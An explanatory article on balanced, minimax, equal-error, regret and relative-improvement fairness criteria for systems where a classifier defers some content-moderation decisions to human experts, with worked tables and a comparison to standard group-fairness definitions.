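# Balanced and minimax error rates across protected groups when a classifier and human experts share decisions

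## How a classifier and human experts produce errors together

Many organisations let a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, decide some cases and have people decide the rest. Social media platforms handle posts this way, and hospitals could do the same with chest X-rays, leaving the doubtful scans to radiologists. Such a system can have a low overall error rate and still be wrong far more often about one group of people than about another. To prevent that, a designer can aim for a low balanced error, the plain average of the groups' error rates, in which a small group counts as much as a large one. Or the designer can aim for minimax error, which means making the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, built each aim into a system with one classifier and several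 human experts. Both aims depend on the combined error rates of the classifier and the people, which can differ a good deal from the error rates of either alone.

### A moderation queue

A platform that moderates posts must decide whether each one breaks its rules. Each post is a case, and its true label is whether it actually breaks them. The classifier uses the post's features, chiefly its text. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern, and it divides the cases into protected groups. Keswani and colleagues used dialect as the attribute. In their dataset of about 25,000 Twitter posts, a dialect-recognition model marked around 36% as African-American English. A moderator who misreads that dialect may well flag harmless posts written in it.

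A deferral rule assigns each post either to the classifier or to a human expert, here a moderator. The classifier, the rule and the moderators make up the combined system, whose output is the final decision. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice in moderation, in which a model catches the plainly prohibited posts and the ambiguous ones go to people, who can draw on cultural context and common sense. A moderator may also know things that never reach the classifier, such as the news event to which a post alludes. Keswani and colleagues call this extra information W. Because of it, the platform usually cannot just train a second model to imitate the moderators.

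The true label is open to some doubt. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid systems that also uses moderation as its example, points out that platforms update their guidelines often and word them vaguely. An "error" is therefore a decision that differs from the answer the platform treats as correct, which the mathematics takes as given.

### Deferral, advice and committees

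Under deferral, either the classifier or a moderator decides each post alone. No person looks at the posts the classifier decides, and the classifier's guesses about the other posts have no effect.

When the classifier gives advice instead, it produces a prediction or a risk score for every case, and a person makes every decision, as when a radiologist consults a computer's reading of a scan. Nalisnick and colleagues call this by far the most popular workflow. The error rate then depends on how people react to the advice, which is a psychological question as much as a statistical one.

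In the committee that Keswani and colleagues designed, the deferral system gives the classifier and each expert a weight between 0 and 1, and sets new weights for every post. It adds up the weights of the experts who vote "violation", plus the classifier's weight times its reported probability of a violation. If the sum exceeds one half, the post counts as a violation. Suppose the classifier reports a probability of 0.3 and has weight 0.4, a moderator with weight 0.5 votes "violation", and another with weight 0.1 votes against. The sum is 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.62, so the post comes down. A moderator fluent in a dialect can therefore have a large influence on decisions about posts in that dialect and little on others. Asking every expert about every post is expensive, so the same paper includes a variant that consults only a few. A committee with one member is equivalent to deferral.

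Most of the mathematics concerns deferral, where either the classifier or a moderator decides each case. The total number of errors is therefore the classifier's errors on the cases it decides plus the moderators' errors on the rest.

### Two kinds of mistake

A group's error is the share of its cases that the combined system gets wrong. It counts both false positives, which here are harmless posts that the system removes, and false negatives, which are violating posts that it leaves up. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system removes, and the false negative rate is the share of violating posts that it leaves up.

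Suppose a group has 2,000 posts, 500 of them violations, and the system gets 300 wrong, an error of 15%. If it wrongly removes 240 posts and misses 60 violations, the false positive rate is 240/1,500, or 16%, and the false negative rate is 60/500, or 12%. If the two counts are swapped, the rates become 4% and 48%. The group error is 15% either way, but the first system wrongly removes more of the group's posts, while the second leaves more violations up.

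An error rate depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content that users produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most of that content is harmless, so the figure is close to a false positive rate. It doesn't show how likely a removal was to be a mistake. If a platform removed 10 of every 1,000 posts, and one of those 10 removals was wrong, wrongful removals would make up 0.1% of all posts but 10% of removals.

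TikTok's accuracy figure uses a different denominator. According to Social Media Today, the company's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the second half of 2025 without human review, and TikTok put the precision of those automated decisions at 97.6%. Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that are right, so it excludes violations that the software left up and posts that people decided. The 97.6% therefore measures accuracy only for the software's positive decisions, and nobody can calculate a group's error rate from it.

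### The group error formula

Three numbers fix a group's error under deferral:

- the deferral rate, d: the share of the group's cases that go to a human expert;
- the classifier's error on kept cases, k: the share it gets wrong among the cases it decides;
- the human error on deferred cases, h: the share that people get wrong among the cases they decide.

In a group of n cases, people receive d × n and the classifier keeps (1 − d) × n. The number of wrong decisions is then (1 − d) × n × k from the classifier plus d × n × h from the people. Dividing by n gives

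**group error = (1 − d) × k + d × h**

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) writes the same sum case by case. A case has a loss of 1 if the classifier keeps it and errs, or if the expert receives it and errs, and 0 otherwise. The average loss over all cases is the error rate of the whole system, and the average within one protected group equals the formula above.

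Now let the queue hold 10,000 posts, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. (The figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Deferral rate | 10% | 25% |
| Kept by the classifier | 7,200 | 1,500 |
| Wrong among kept posts | 288 (4%) | 180 (12%) |
| Deferred to moderators | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong among deferred posts | 112 (14%) | 120 (24%) |
| All wrong decisions | 400 | 300 |
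| Group error | 5% | 15% |

The system gets 700 of the 10,000 posts wrong, an overall error rate of 7%. This is close to group A's 5% because group A supplies 80% of the posts (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%). A manager who sees only the overall rate can't tell that group B's error rate, 15%, is three times group A's.

Group B has higher error rates than group A with both the classifier and the moderators, and more of its posts go to the moderators, where the error is higher. Lowering group B's deferral rate to group A's 10% would return 300 posts to the classifier that it had passed on for a reason, so the error rates of both the classifier and the moderators would change. The formula gives group B an error of 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 24% = 13.2% only if the 12% and 24% stay fixed, so this result doesn't show that the platform should defer fewer of group B's posts.

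### Deferral selects the cases

Both k and h describe only the cases that each party actually receives. Testing the classifier or the moderators on every post would give different numbers. To see how different they can be, suppose that in group B the classifier would get 200 of the 500 deferred posts wrong if it had to decide them, and the moderators would get 240 of the 1,500 kept posts wrong.

| Wrong decisions, group B | 1,500 kept posts | 500 deferred posts | All 2,000 posts |
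|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 180 (12%) | 200 (40%) | 380 (19%) |
| Moderators alone | 240 (16%) | 120 (24%) | 360 (18%) |
| Combined system | 180 (12%) | 120 (24%) | 300 (15%) |

The classifier alone errs on 19% of the posts and the moderators alone on 18%, but the combined system errs on only 15%. If the platform picked the moderators' 500 posts at random, the expected error would be 0.75 × 19% + 0.25 × 18% = 18.75%. The entire difference of 3.75 percentage points comes from which posts the moderators receive.

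The same table also shows the effect of deferring less. If the 300 posts returned to the classifier are typical of the deferred ones, it gets 40% of them wrong, or 120. With its existing 180 errors and the 48 that moderators make on the 200 posts still deferred, group B's error rate rises to 17.4%, rather than falling to 13.2% as the naive sum implied.

Selection also distorts comparisons of the moderators' and classifier's error rates. The moderators make 80 fewer mistakes on the posts they receive than the classifier would, even though their 24% error rate on those posts is twice the classifier's 12% on the posts it keeps. They do worse on these posts than on the rest of the queue because the posts are harder for everyone. Punzi and colleagues raise this possibility as a limit on the whole approach, since an expert who is called only for difficult cases may run into the same difficulties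 as the system.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported Meta's statement that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing against violating content. Employees had told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both can be true, and the average doesn't show which posts should go to the AI systems and which to human moderators. If the moderators do better on non-English posts, those are the ones worth deferring to them.

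*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, except in a special case, the best model for full automation is not the best model when people decide some of the cases. The classifier's accuracy on posts that people decide doesn't affect the final decisions, and a model that is less accurate on those posts can be more accurate on the rest.

### Rejecting at a fixed cost, deferring to a particular person

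The older way of choosing which cases a classifier passes on does not depend on who receives them. Research on classifiers that can abstain goes back to at least 1970 (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). A model has reason to abstain when a case is ambiguous because its features fit either label, or novel because it is unlike anything in the training data.

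C. K. Chow's classic rule for abstention assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed penalty c to each abstention. If the probability of a violation is p, the best guess is wrong with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the rule abstains when that exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, where the classifier answers positive if p is above 0.8, answers negative if p is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The rule requires choosing c beforehand, which is often awkward. The alternative is to fix the share of cases that the model must answer and minimise its error on those. Punzi and colleagues report that the two formulations are equivalent in theory.

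A fixed rejection cost c assumes that whoever takes over is equally good on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this constant with the loss that the human decision-maker incurs on each case, and proved that rejection is the special case in which that loss never varies. They called the general problem learning to defer, which means training the deferral rule, usually together with the classifier, on data about how well the human experts decide. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also credits them with bringing the expert's decisions into the cost.

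Mozannar and Sontag show that, to minimize the total number of errors, a case should go to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Suppose the classifier's best guess on a post has a 70% chance of being right. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 sends the post to a moderator, but the ideal rule leaves it with the classifier if the moderator on duty gets such posts right only 60% of the time. On another post, the classifier's chance is 90%, so Chow's rule leaves it with the classifier, but the ideal rule sends it to a moderator who knows the dialect and is right 97% of the time.

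Madras and colleagues give a medical example in which a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment passes possible cases to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. They add that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should probably defer that group's cases less often. In the formula, a rejection rule sets d without regard to h.

They also compared learning to defer with learning to reject using simulated people. On records of criminal defendants, they trained a second classifier to stand in for the human, gave it information that the first one lacked, and then flipped its answers 30% of the time for defendants below the average age. Although this stand-in was less accurate overall than the first classifier, the most accurate system combined the two. At each deferral rate, the system that learned to defer did better than the one that learned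 to reject. Randomly flipped answers are a crude substitute for the errors of a tired or prejudiced official, so the experiment is better evidence that deferral can help than of how much it would help.

The ideal rule may also require information that the platform doesn't have. The moderator's extra information makes deferral worthwhile, but the platform must apply the rule before anyone has looked at that information. Suppose two kinds of post look identical to the software and are equally common, and the classifier is right on 70% of each kind. The moderator recognises the context of the first kind and is right 95% of the time, but is right only 55% of the time on the second. The moderator's average accuracy is 75%, so the best available rule defers every such post and the system is right 75% of the time. A rule that could distinguish the two kinds would defer only the first and reach 82.5%.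 Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such a gap disappears only when the extra information never changes which party is more likely to be right.

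## Choosing between overall, balanced, minimax and equal error

The group error formula gives a platform one error rate per group, and the platform must then decide which combination of rates it prefers. A new deferral rule or a different rota of moderators will often lower one group's error and raise another's. Suppose that the platform has tested four policies on its queue of 8,000 posts from group A and 2,000 from group B. P1 is the system already described, with an error of 5% for group A and 15% for group B. P2 has errors of 7% and 11%, P3 has 9.5% and 10%, and P4 has 12% for both. (These figures are imaginary too.)

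### Four criteria, four policies

Let e_g stand for the error of group g, n_g for its number of cases, n for the number of cases in all groups together, and K for the number of groups. The criteria are then:

- overall error: the sum over groups of (n_g / n) × e_g, which the platform minimises;
- balanced error: the sum of the e_g divided by K, which the platform minimises;
- minimax error: the lowest value, over all available policies, of the largest e_g;
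- equal error: the condition that e_1 = e_2 = … = e_K.

Many papers use "balanced error" for the average of the false positive and false negative rates, which is different from balanced error across groups. Equal error is a condition rather than a quantity to minimise. A system that gets half of every group's posts wrong meets it, so a designer who wants equality would normally look for the lowest error rate that all groups can share.

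| Policy | Error A | Error B | Overall error | Balanced error | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5% | 15% | **7.0%** | 10% | B, 15% | 10 points |
| P2 | 7% | 11% | 7.8% | **9%** | B, 11% | 4 points |
| P3 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.6% | 9.75% | **B, 10%** | 0.5 points |
| P4 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | both, 12% | **0 points** |

Each criterion leads to a different policy. P1 has the lowest overall error, P2 the lowest balanced error and P3 the lowest worst-group error, and only P4 has equal errors across groups.

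Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, add a compromise between overall and minimax error. The designer sets a bound γ that no group's error may exceed, then minimises overall error among the policies that meet it. With a bound of 15%, the platform chooses P1, and with any bound from 11% up to just under 15%, it chooses P2. From 10% up to just under 11%, only P3 qualifies. No policy meets a bound below 10%, which is the minimax error of this menu.

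### The criteria as weights on mistakes

Overall error gives every mistake the same weight. The platform can turn it into balanced error by weighting each case by n / (K × n_g), where n is the number of cases, K is the number of groups and n_g is the size of the case's group. A post from group A then has weight 10,000 / (2 × 8,000) = 0.625, and a post from group B has weight 10,000 / (2 × 2,000) = 2.5. P2 makes 560 mistakes in group A and 220 in group B, which add up to 560 × 0.625 + 220 × 2.5 = 900 after weighting, so its balanced error is 900 / 10,000 = 9%. Keswani and colleagues note the same equivalence for their balanced system. It lets a designer train for balanced error by weighting the training cases.

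The weights in a criterion determine which trades it allows. Moving from P1 to P2 prevents 80 mistakes in group B and causes 160 in group A. That is a bad trade if all mistakes weigh the same, but a good one if a mistake in group B weighs four times as much, as it does under balanced error. Moving from P2 to P3 prevents only 20 more mistakes in group B and causes 200 more in group A. This is a bad trade even under balanced error, because it causes ten mistakes for each one it prevents.

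In minimax error, the group weights depend on the policy, as if an opponent saw the platform's policy and then divided a total weight of 1 between the groups to make the weighted error as large as possible. A weighted average can't exceed its largest entry, so the opponent puts all the weight on the worst group, and the weighted error becomes that group's error. The platform's best policy is therefore the one with the lowest worst-group error. Under P1, P2 and P3, the opponent puts all the weight on group B. Group A's error has no effect until it exceeds group B's, which is why a platform minimizing worst-group error accepts the ten-for-one trade.

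The platform could choose a heavy weight for group B instead of using the opponent, but a heavier weight does not always make the result fairer. With weight w on group B and 1 − w on group A, P1 is best when w is below 1/3, P2 between 1/3 and 5/7, and P3 above 5/7. (Overall error corresponds to w = 0.2 and balanced error to w = 0.5.) *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that raising the weight reduces the disparity until the groups' risks are equal, but can increase it after that. For example, if the platform also had a policy with errors of 14% for group A and 9% for group B, that policy would be best for any w above about 0.82, and would leave group A five percentage points worse off.

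Balanced error also depends on how the platform draws the groups. If it divided group A into four dialects of 2,000 posts each, all with group A's error, there would be five groups of equal size. Balanced error would then equal overall error, and the platform would go back to P1 although nobody's treatment had changed. Such a split doesn't change minimax error, because the largest group error stays the same.

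### Efficient rules and equal-error rules

A platform that considered only the worst group's error could make avoidable errors in the other group. Suppose a fifth policy had an error of 10% for both groups. Its worst-group error would be the same as P3's, so the minimax criterion would rank the two policies equally, although P3 is better for group A and no worse for group B.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, close this loophole. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no available classifier dominates it, so lowering one group's error would raise another's. They describe efficient classifiers as doing "no unnecessary harm", and choose from among them one with the lowest worst-group risk, where risk means average loss. The error bound of Diana and colleagues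 has the same effect if γ equals the minimax error, because a policy that dominated the chosen one would also satisfy the bound and have a lower overall error, so it would have been chosen instead.

P1, P2 and P3 are efficient, but P4 is not, because P2 and P3 are both better for both groups. In general, every group does at least as well under a minimax rule as under any available equal-error rule. Let c be the common error under the equal-error rule and m the worst-group error under the minimax rule. The equal-error rule is one of the available rules and its worst-group error is c, so m is at most c. No group's error exceeds m under the minimax rule, so none exceeds c. If any group's error is below c under the minimax rule, the equal-error rule has inflated that group's error.

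If a regulator still insists on equal error rates, Martinez and colleagues recommend starting from the minimax rule and raising the other groups' errors to match the worst. This leaves every group at least as well off as any other equal-error rule would. Starting from P3, the platform would reverse about 49 of group A's 8,000 decisions at random. That adds 40 mistakes on balance and brings both groups' error rates to 10%, compared with 12% under P4. This would be an absurd way to run a moderation queue, but it shows that exact equality can require making extra mistakes on purpose. If an efficient rule with equal errors exists, it is also a minimax rule, so the two goals don't conflict.

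With only two groups, the efficient rule with the smallest gap is also the minimax rule. With three groups, these can be different rules. For example, one rule might have errors of 6%, 10% and 9%, and another 9%, 11% and 8.5%. The second is efficient because it has a lower error for the third group, and its gap is smaller, at 2.5 points against 4. But its worst-group error is 11%, against 10% for the first.

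Trained systems do not always show the expected trade-offs between these criteria. Keswani and colleagues tested their committees on the Twitter posts with 20 simulated experts, most of them less accurate on African-American English. The system trained for overall accuracy had an average error of 3% on posts in that dialect and 11% on the others. Training for balanced error brought the rates to 2% and 8%, and minimax training to 3% and 2%. The minimax system also had the lowest overall error, 2% against 8% for the system trained for overall accuracy. A system that truly minimised overall error could not have a higher overall error than another system of the same kind, so training for overall accuracy had evidently missed the best solution. This may be partly because it minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes. A designer should therefore train for several criteria and compare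 the results before assuming that fairness reduces overall accuracy.

### Equal standing and the worst-off group

The argument for minimizing overall error is that a wrongful removal is equally bad whoever wrote the post, so the platform should make as few mistakes as it can. The argument for balanced error is based on how the policy treats groups. When the platform minimizes overall error, a group that supplies 2% of the posts has almost no influence on the choice of policy, and the platform can neglect it with little effect on the overall error rate. Balanced error prevents that neglect, but it counts a mistake about a member of the majority for less than a mistake about a member of the minority, which someone who puts individuals first may find hard to accept.

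Supporters of minimax error often appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). Rawls was writing about income, wealth, powers and offices, and about the economic system that distributes them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes his subject as the basic structure of society. The error rates of a moderation queue are very different from these subjects, so the principle supports minimax error only by analogy.

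The analogy is loose in at least one important respect, since Rawls's least advantaged are people with a poor position in society, whereas minimax error favours whichever group has the highest error rate. In the Twitter experiment, the classifier alone had an error rate of 4% on posts in African-American English and 14% on the others, so minimax training mainly benefited the writers of the other posts.

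Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, object to group averages. The people who fare worst may belong to a group that does well on average, and a rule based only on the worst group's average will miss them. Suppose that 400 of group A's posts are in a regional dialect and that P1 gets 120 of them wrong. Their error is 30%, twice group B's, but group A's average of 5% hides it. The platform can treat that dialect as a separate group, but only if it knows about the dialect.

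The same paper says that Martinez and colleagues give no moral reason for measuring fairness by accuracy. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) observes that minimax fairness treats inaccuracy, or a high training loss, as the only source of harm. That is a substantial assumption in content moderation, because a wrongful removal can silence someone and a missed violation can expose people to abuse.

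### Levelling down and the egalitarian reply

The main objection to equal error is that it permits levelling down, or reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, give the philosophers' version, in which a strict egalitarian must prefer an allocation of (1, 1) between two people to one of (1, 10), although nobody gains from it. Diana and colleagues apply the objection to predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families assessed by such a system are disadvantaged, so raising the error for some of them takes nothing from the privileged.

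*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how levelling down happens, using an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and catches a smaller share of future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by changing uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". No Black patient benefits, and the system misses more cancers in white patients. Software that equalises the two rates while preserving accuracy will tend to do some levelling down, because reversing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly in either group.

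To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data about income. They enforced three fairness measures in turn, and each time the gap narrowed partly because performance worsened for the better-off group. They concede that these results do not show whether the loss was needed to help the other group. Developers usually report only the gap, which does not show whether performance improved for either group.

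*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a deployed system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement about who sees its advertisements. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measured. It also raised advertisers' costs, so recipients saw fewer advertisements for opportunities, which the compliance metrics did not prevent.

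Egalitarians answer that unequal errors are wrong in themselves. Kuppler and colleagues argue that people may deserve or need different amounts of a resource, but that nobody deserves a higher chance of a mistaken prediction. They conclude that only equal errors are legitimate unless there is a good justification for unequal ones, and they would apply this to people with different levels of education as well as to protected groups. Their premise is plausible, but it does not support P4. P4 makes 200 more mistakes than P3 for group A and 40 more for group B, and the members of these groups do not deserve those extra mistakes either.

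A more moderate egalitarian values equality alongside accuracy. Gaps in error rates can stigmatise a group and weaken trust between groups, even when every group's error rate is falling. Someone with this view might accept 40 extra mistakes in group A to bring both groups to 10%. But levelling down can be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the case to show that equal treatment can express contempt for the people who asked for it.

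They accept levelling down in some cases. Benton County, Oregon, once suspended all marriage licences while the courts settled the state's marriage law, as a temporary step towards same-sex marriage. Levelling down may also be reasonable when the good is scarce, as with college sports budgets that have long favoured men. They do not think this applies to the accuracy of a cancer screen, since one patient's correct result takes nothing from another. Moderators' time, however, is scarce, because an hour spent on group A's posts cannot be spent on group B's. Moving moderators from A to B can therefore produce a change like that from P1 to P2, which raises group A's error but is not levelling down, because group B benefits.

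Other proposals limit how badly any group may fare. Mittelstadt and colleagues would require a minimum rate of performance for every group, much as an error bound does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a rule that no group may fall below its own baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the platform used each group's present position under P1 as the baseline, it would have to reject P2 and P3 as well, since both raise group A's error.

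### Where minimax error goes wrong

Some groups have a high error whatever the platform does, perhaps because their posts are ambiguous to everybody or the labels are unreliable. Such a group can have the highest error under every policy. Minimizing the maximum error then means directing all effort towards that group, however little this reduces its error.

Unreliable labels can even reverse which group appears worse off. Suppose that 9% of group B's labels are wrong at random and that group A's are all correct. A system that always gave the right answer would still have a measured error of 9% for group B. A system with a true error of t would have a measured error of 9% + 0.82 × t, because some of its errors would match wrong labels. Group B's measured errors of 15%, 11% and 10% under P1, P2 and P3 then correspond to true errors of about 7.3%, 2.4% and 1.2%. P3 is the minimax choice on measured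 errors, but it leaves group A much worse off than group B, with an error of 9.5%. On true errors, the minimax choice is P2, whose worst-group error is 7%. Martinez and colleagues explicitly confine their method to problems with trustworthy labels.

Minimax error also fails if the designer applies it to only one kind of mistake. Diana and colleagues observe that a system can bring every group's false positive rate to zero by never making a positive decision. A platform that removed nothing would never wrongly remove a harmless post, but it would miss every violation. If 500 of group B's 2,000 posts were violations, group B's error would be 25%. Similarly, removing every post would bring the false negative rate to zero but wrongly remove every harmless post. The sensible version limits the false positive rate and minimises overall error within that limit, so that missed violations still count.

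### Regret and relative improvement

One remedy for unequal difficulty is to compare each group with the best that the platform could do for it. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define regret as the risk of a model for a group minus the lowest risk that any available model achieves for that group. They then minimise the largest regret. In terms of error, with e_g* for the lowest available error for group g,

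**regret of group g = e_g − e_g\***

Their example uses two sources of numbers, one that always gives 0.1 and one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, must serve for both averages, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the number drawn. The worst-case loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so the minimax choice is 0.6. Both worst cases occur on the random source, where even the best possible estimate, 0.5, would lose 0.25. Regret instead measures how much more an estimate loses on a source than the better of the two options would. The largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, because 0.6 is far too high for the constant source. Minimising the largest regret therefore leads to 0.3, the better estimate of the two averages taken together.

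Regret has its own weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang also demonstrate. Suppose that one model has errors of 50% and 90% for two groups, another has 51% and 40%, and a third has 0% and 100%. The best available errors are 0% and 40%, so the models' largest regrets are 50, 51 and 60 points. Minimizing the largest regret selects the first model, even though the second model's error is only one point higher for the first group and is 50 points lower for the second. Minimax selects the second model, which seems clearly better. The third model causes this difference because regret for the first group is measured against its 0% error, which no reasonable compromise can come close to.

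Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that regret treats a point of error as equally significant in every group. They start from a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer, and measure how much of the possible improvement on it each group receives. If b_g is group g's error under the baseline,

**relative improvement of group g = (b_g − e_g) / (b_g − e_g\*)**

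A value of 100% means the group gets its best available error, 0% means it does no better than under the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse. The designer chooses the model that makes the lowest of these values as high as possible.

The two remedies lead to different choices from the menu. Suppose the baseline is to leave every post up, so its error is the share of posts that are violations, which is 10% in group A and 25% in group B. The lowest available errors are 5% for group A and 10% for group B.

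| Policy | Regret A | Regret B | Highest regret | Improvement A | Improvement B | Lowest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 67% | **67%** |
| P2 | 2 | 1 | **2** | 60% | 93% | 60% |
| P3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| P4 | 7 | 2 | 7 | −40% | 87% | −40% |

Minimax regret leads to P2, and maximin relative improvement leads to P1. The table also shows that group A's error of 9.5% under P3 is barely lower than it would be with no moderation, and that under P4 its error is higher than with no moderation.

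Han and colleagues found a similar contrast in census data from North Dakota. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers from age, which was about ten times as useful for non-white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement and the white group −74%, leaving it worse off than the baseline. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the regrets are 1.74 and 1.8 units, almost equal in absolute terms. Maximising the lowest relative improvement, their own criterion, gave both groups 57%. They prove that this criterion never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available models.

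Relative improvement provides that protection, but it is very sensitive to the baseline. If violations made up 12% of group A's posts instead of 10%, P2 would give group A 5/7 of its possible improvement, or 71%, and the platform would choose P2 over P1. This small change would lower group B's error from 15% to 11%. Han and colleagues say that no single criterion dominates, and they recommend relative improvement mainly where groups differ greatly in how predictable they are.

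Both remedies also take each group's best available error as given, although the platform has some control over it. Group B's best error may be 10% only because none of the moderators reads its dialect well. If hiring moderators who do would lower that error to 6%, group B's regret under P2 would rise from 1 point to 5. A platform that never looks for such moderators will still report 1 point.

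## How these criteria relate to the standard definitions of group fairness

Balanced and minimax error depend only on each group's error rate. The better-known definitions of group fairness compare other rates, such as how often each group receives a positive decision or how reliable those decisions are. Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers proposed several such definitions for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and showed at the time that they cannot all hold at once. A system can have the lowest possible balanced and minimax error and still violate all of these definitions, and a system that meets several of them can have a very high error.

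### The definitions applied to the final decision

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, write three of the standard definitions for the final decision of a combined system. In the moderation queue, where a positive decision is a removal, they are:

- demographic parity: the system removes the same share of every group's posts;
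- equality of opportunity: it removes the same share of every group's violations, so true positive rates are equal;
- equalised odds: it removes the same share of every group's violations and the same share of every group's harmless posts, so both true and false positive rates are equal.

In practice a designer allows a small gap between the groups instead of exact equality.

The fourth definition, within-group calibration, applies to scores. Among a group's posts with a score of 0.3, 30% must be violations, and likewise for every other score and group. A moderator who only answers yes or no gives no score, so Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, assign each decision a score equal to the share of actual positives among the cases that received it. For the final decision, the counterpart of calibration then requires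 that removals be equally reliable in every group, and that decisions to leave a post up be equally reliable too. The reliability of removals is their precision, which this literature calls the positive predictive value. Predictive parity means that this value is equal across groups.

P1, the platform's current policy, fails all four. As before, 10% of group A's posts and 25% of group B's are violations. Suppose group A's 400 mistakes consist of 216 wrongful removals and 184 missed violations, and group B's 300 mistakes consist of 240 wrongful removals and 60 missed violations.

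| P1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 832 of 8,000 (10.4%) | 680 of 2,000 (34%) |
| Violations removed | 616 of 800 (77%) | 440 of 500 (88%) |
| Harmless posts removed | 216 of 7,200 (3%) | 240 of 1,500 (16%) |
| Removals that are right | 74% | 65% |
| Group error | 5% | 15% |

Equality of opportunity needs care here because the positive decision is the removal of a post, which nobody wants. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had in mind a decision that people want, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. On true positive rates alone, which the criterion compares, the platform appears to serve group B better, since it catches 88% of that group's violations. People who write harmless posts have more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is more than five times as high in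 group B.

Each standard definition requires the groups to be equal in some respect, whereas balanced and minimax error do not. Equalised odds also separates false positives from false negatives, which group error adds together. Calibration ensures that a score means the same thing in every group. Without it, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, anyone who acts on the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

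Demographic parity differs from the other definitions because it ignores whether decisions are right. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, explain that many legal and professional frameworks use it partly because it needs no reliable true labels. But a system with zero error in both groups would remove 10% of group A's posts and 25% of group B's, which violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues point out that the definition also lets an organisation choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages match.

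### Equal errors with unequal rates, and the reverse

The link between group error and the two error rates is a weighted average. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its cases that are truly positive. Then

**group error = p × false negative rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate**

Two groups can therefore have the same error with very different rates, or the same rates with different errors.

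| | Base rate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 50% | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Group D | 50% | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Group E | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Group F | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |

Groups C and D both have an error rate of 10%. If no available rule could bring either group below 10%, the system would have the lowest possible balanced and minimax error. Yet it wrongly flags 18% of the negative cases in group C and 2% of those in group D. It gives positive decisions to 58% of group C and 42% of group D, and these decisions are right 84% of the time in C and 98% in D. The system therefore violates all four standard definitions, even though the base rates are equal.

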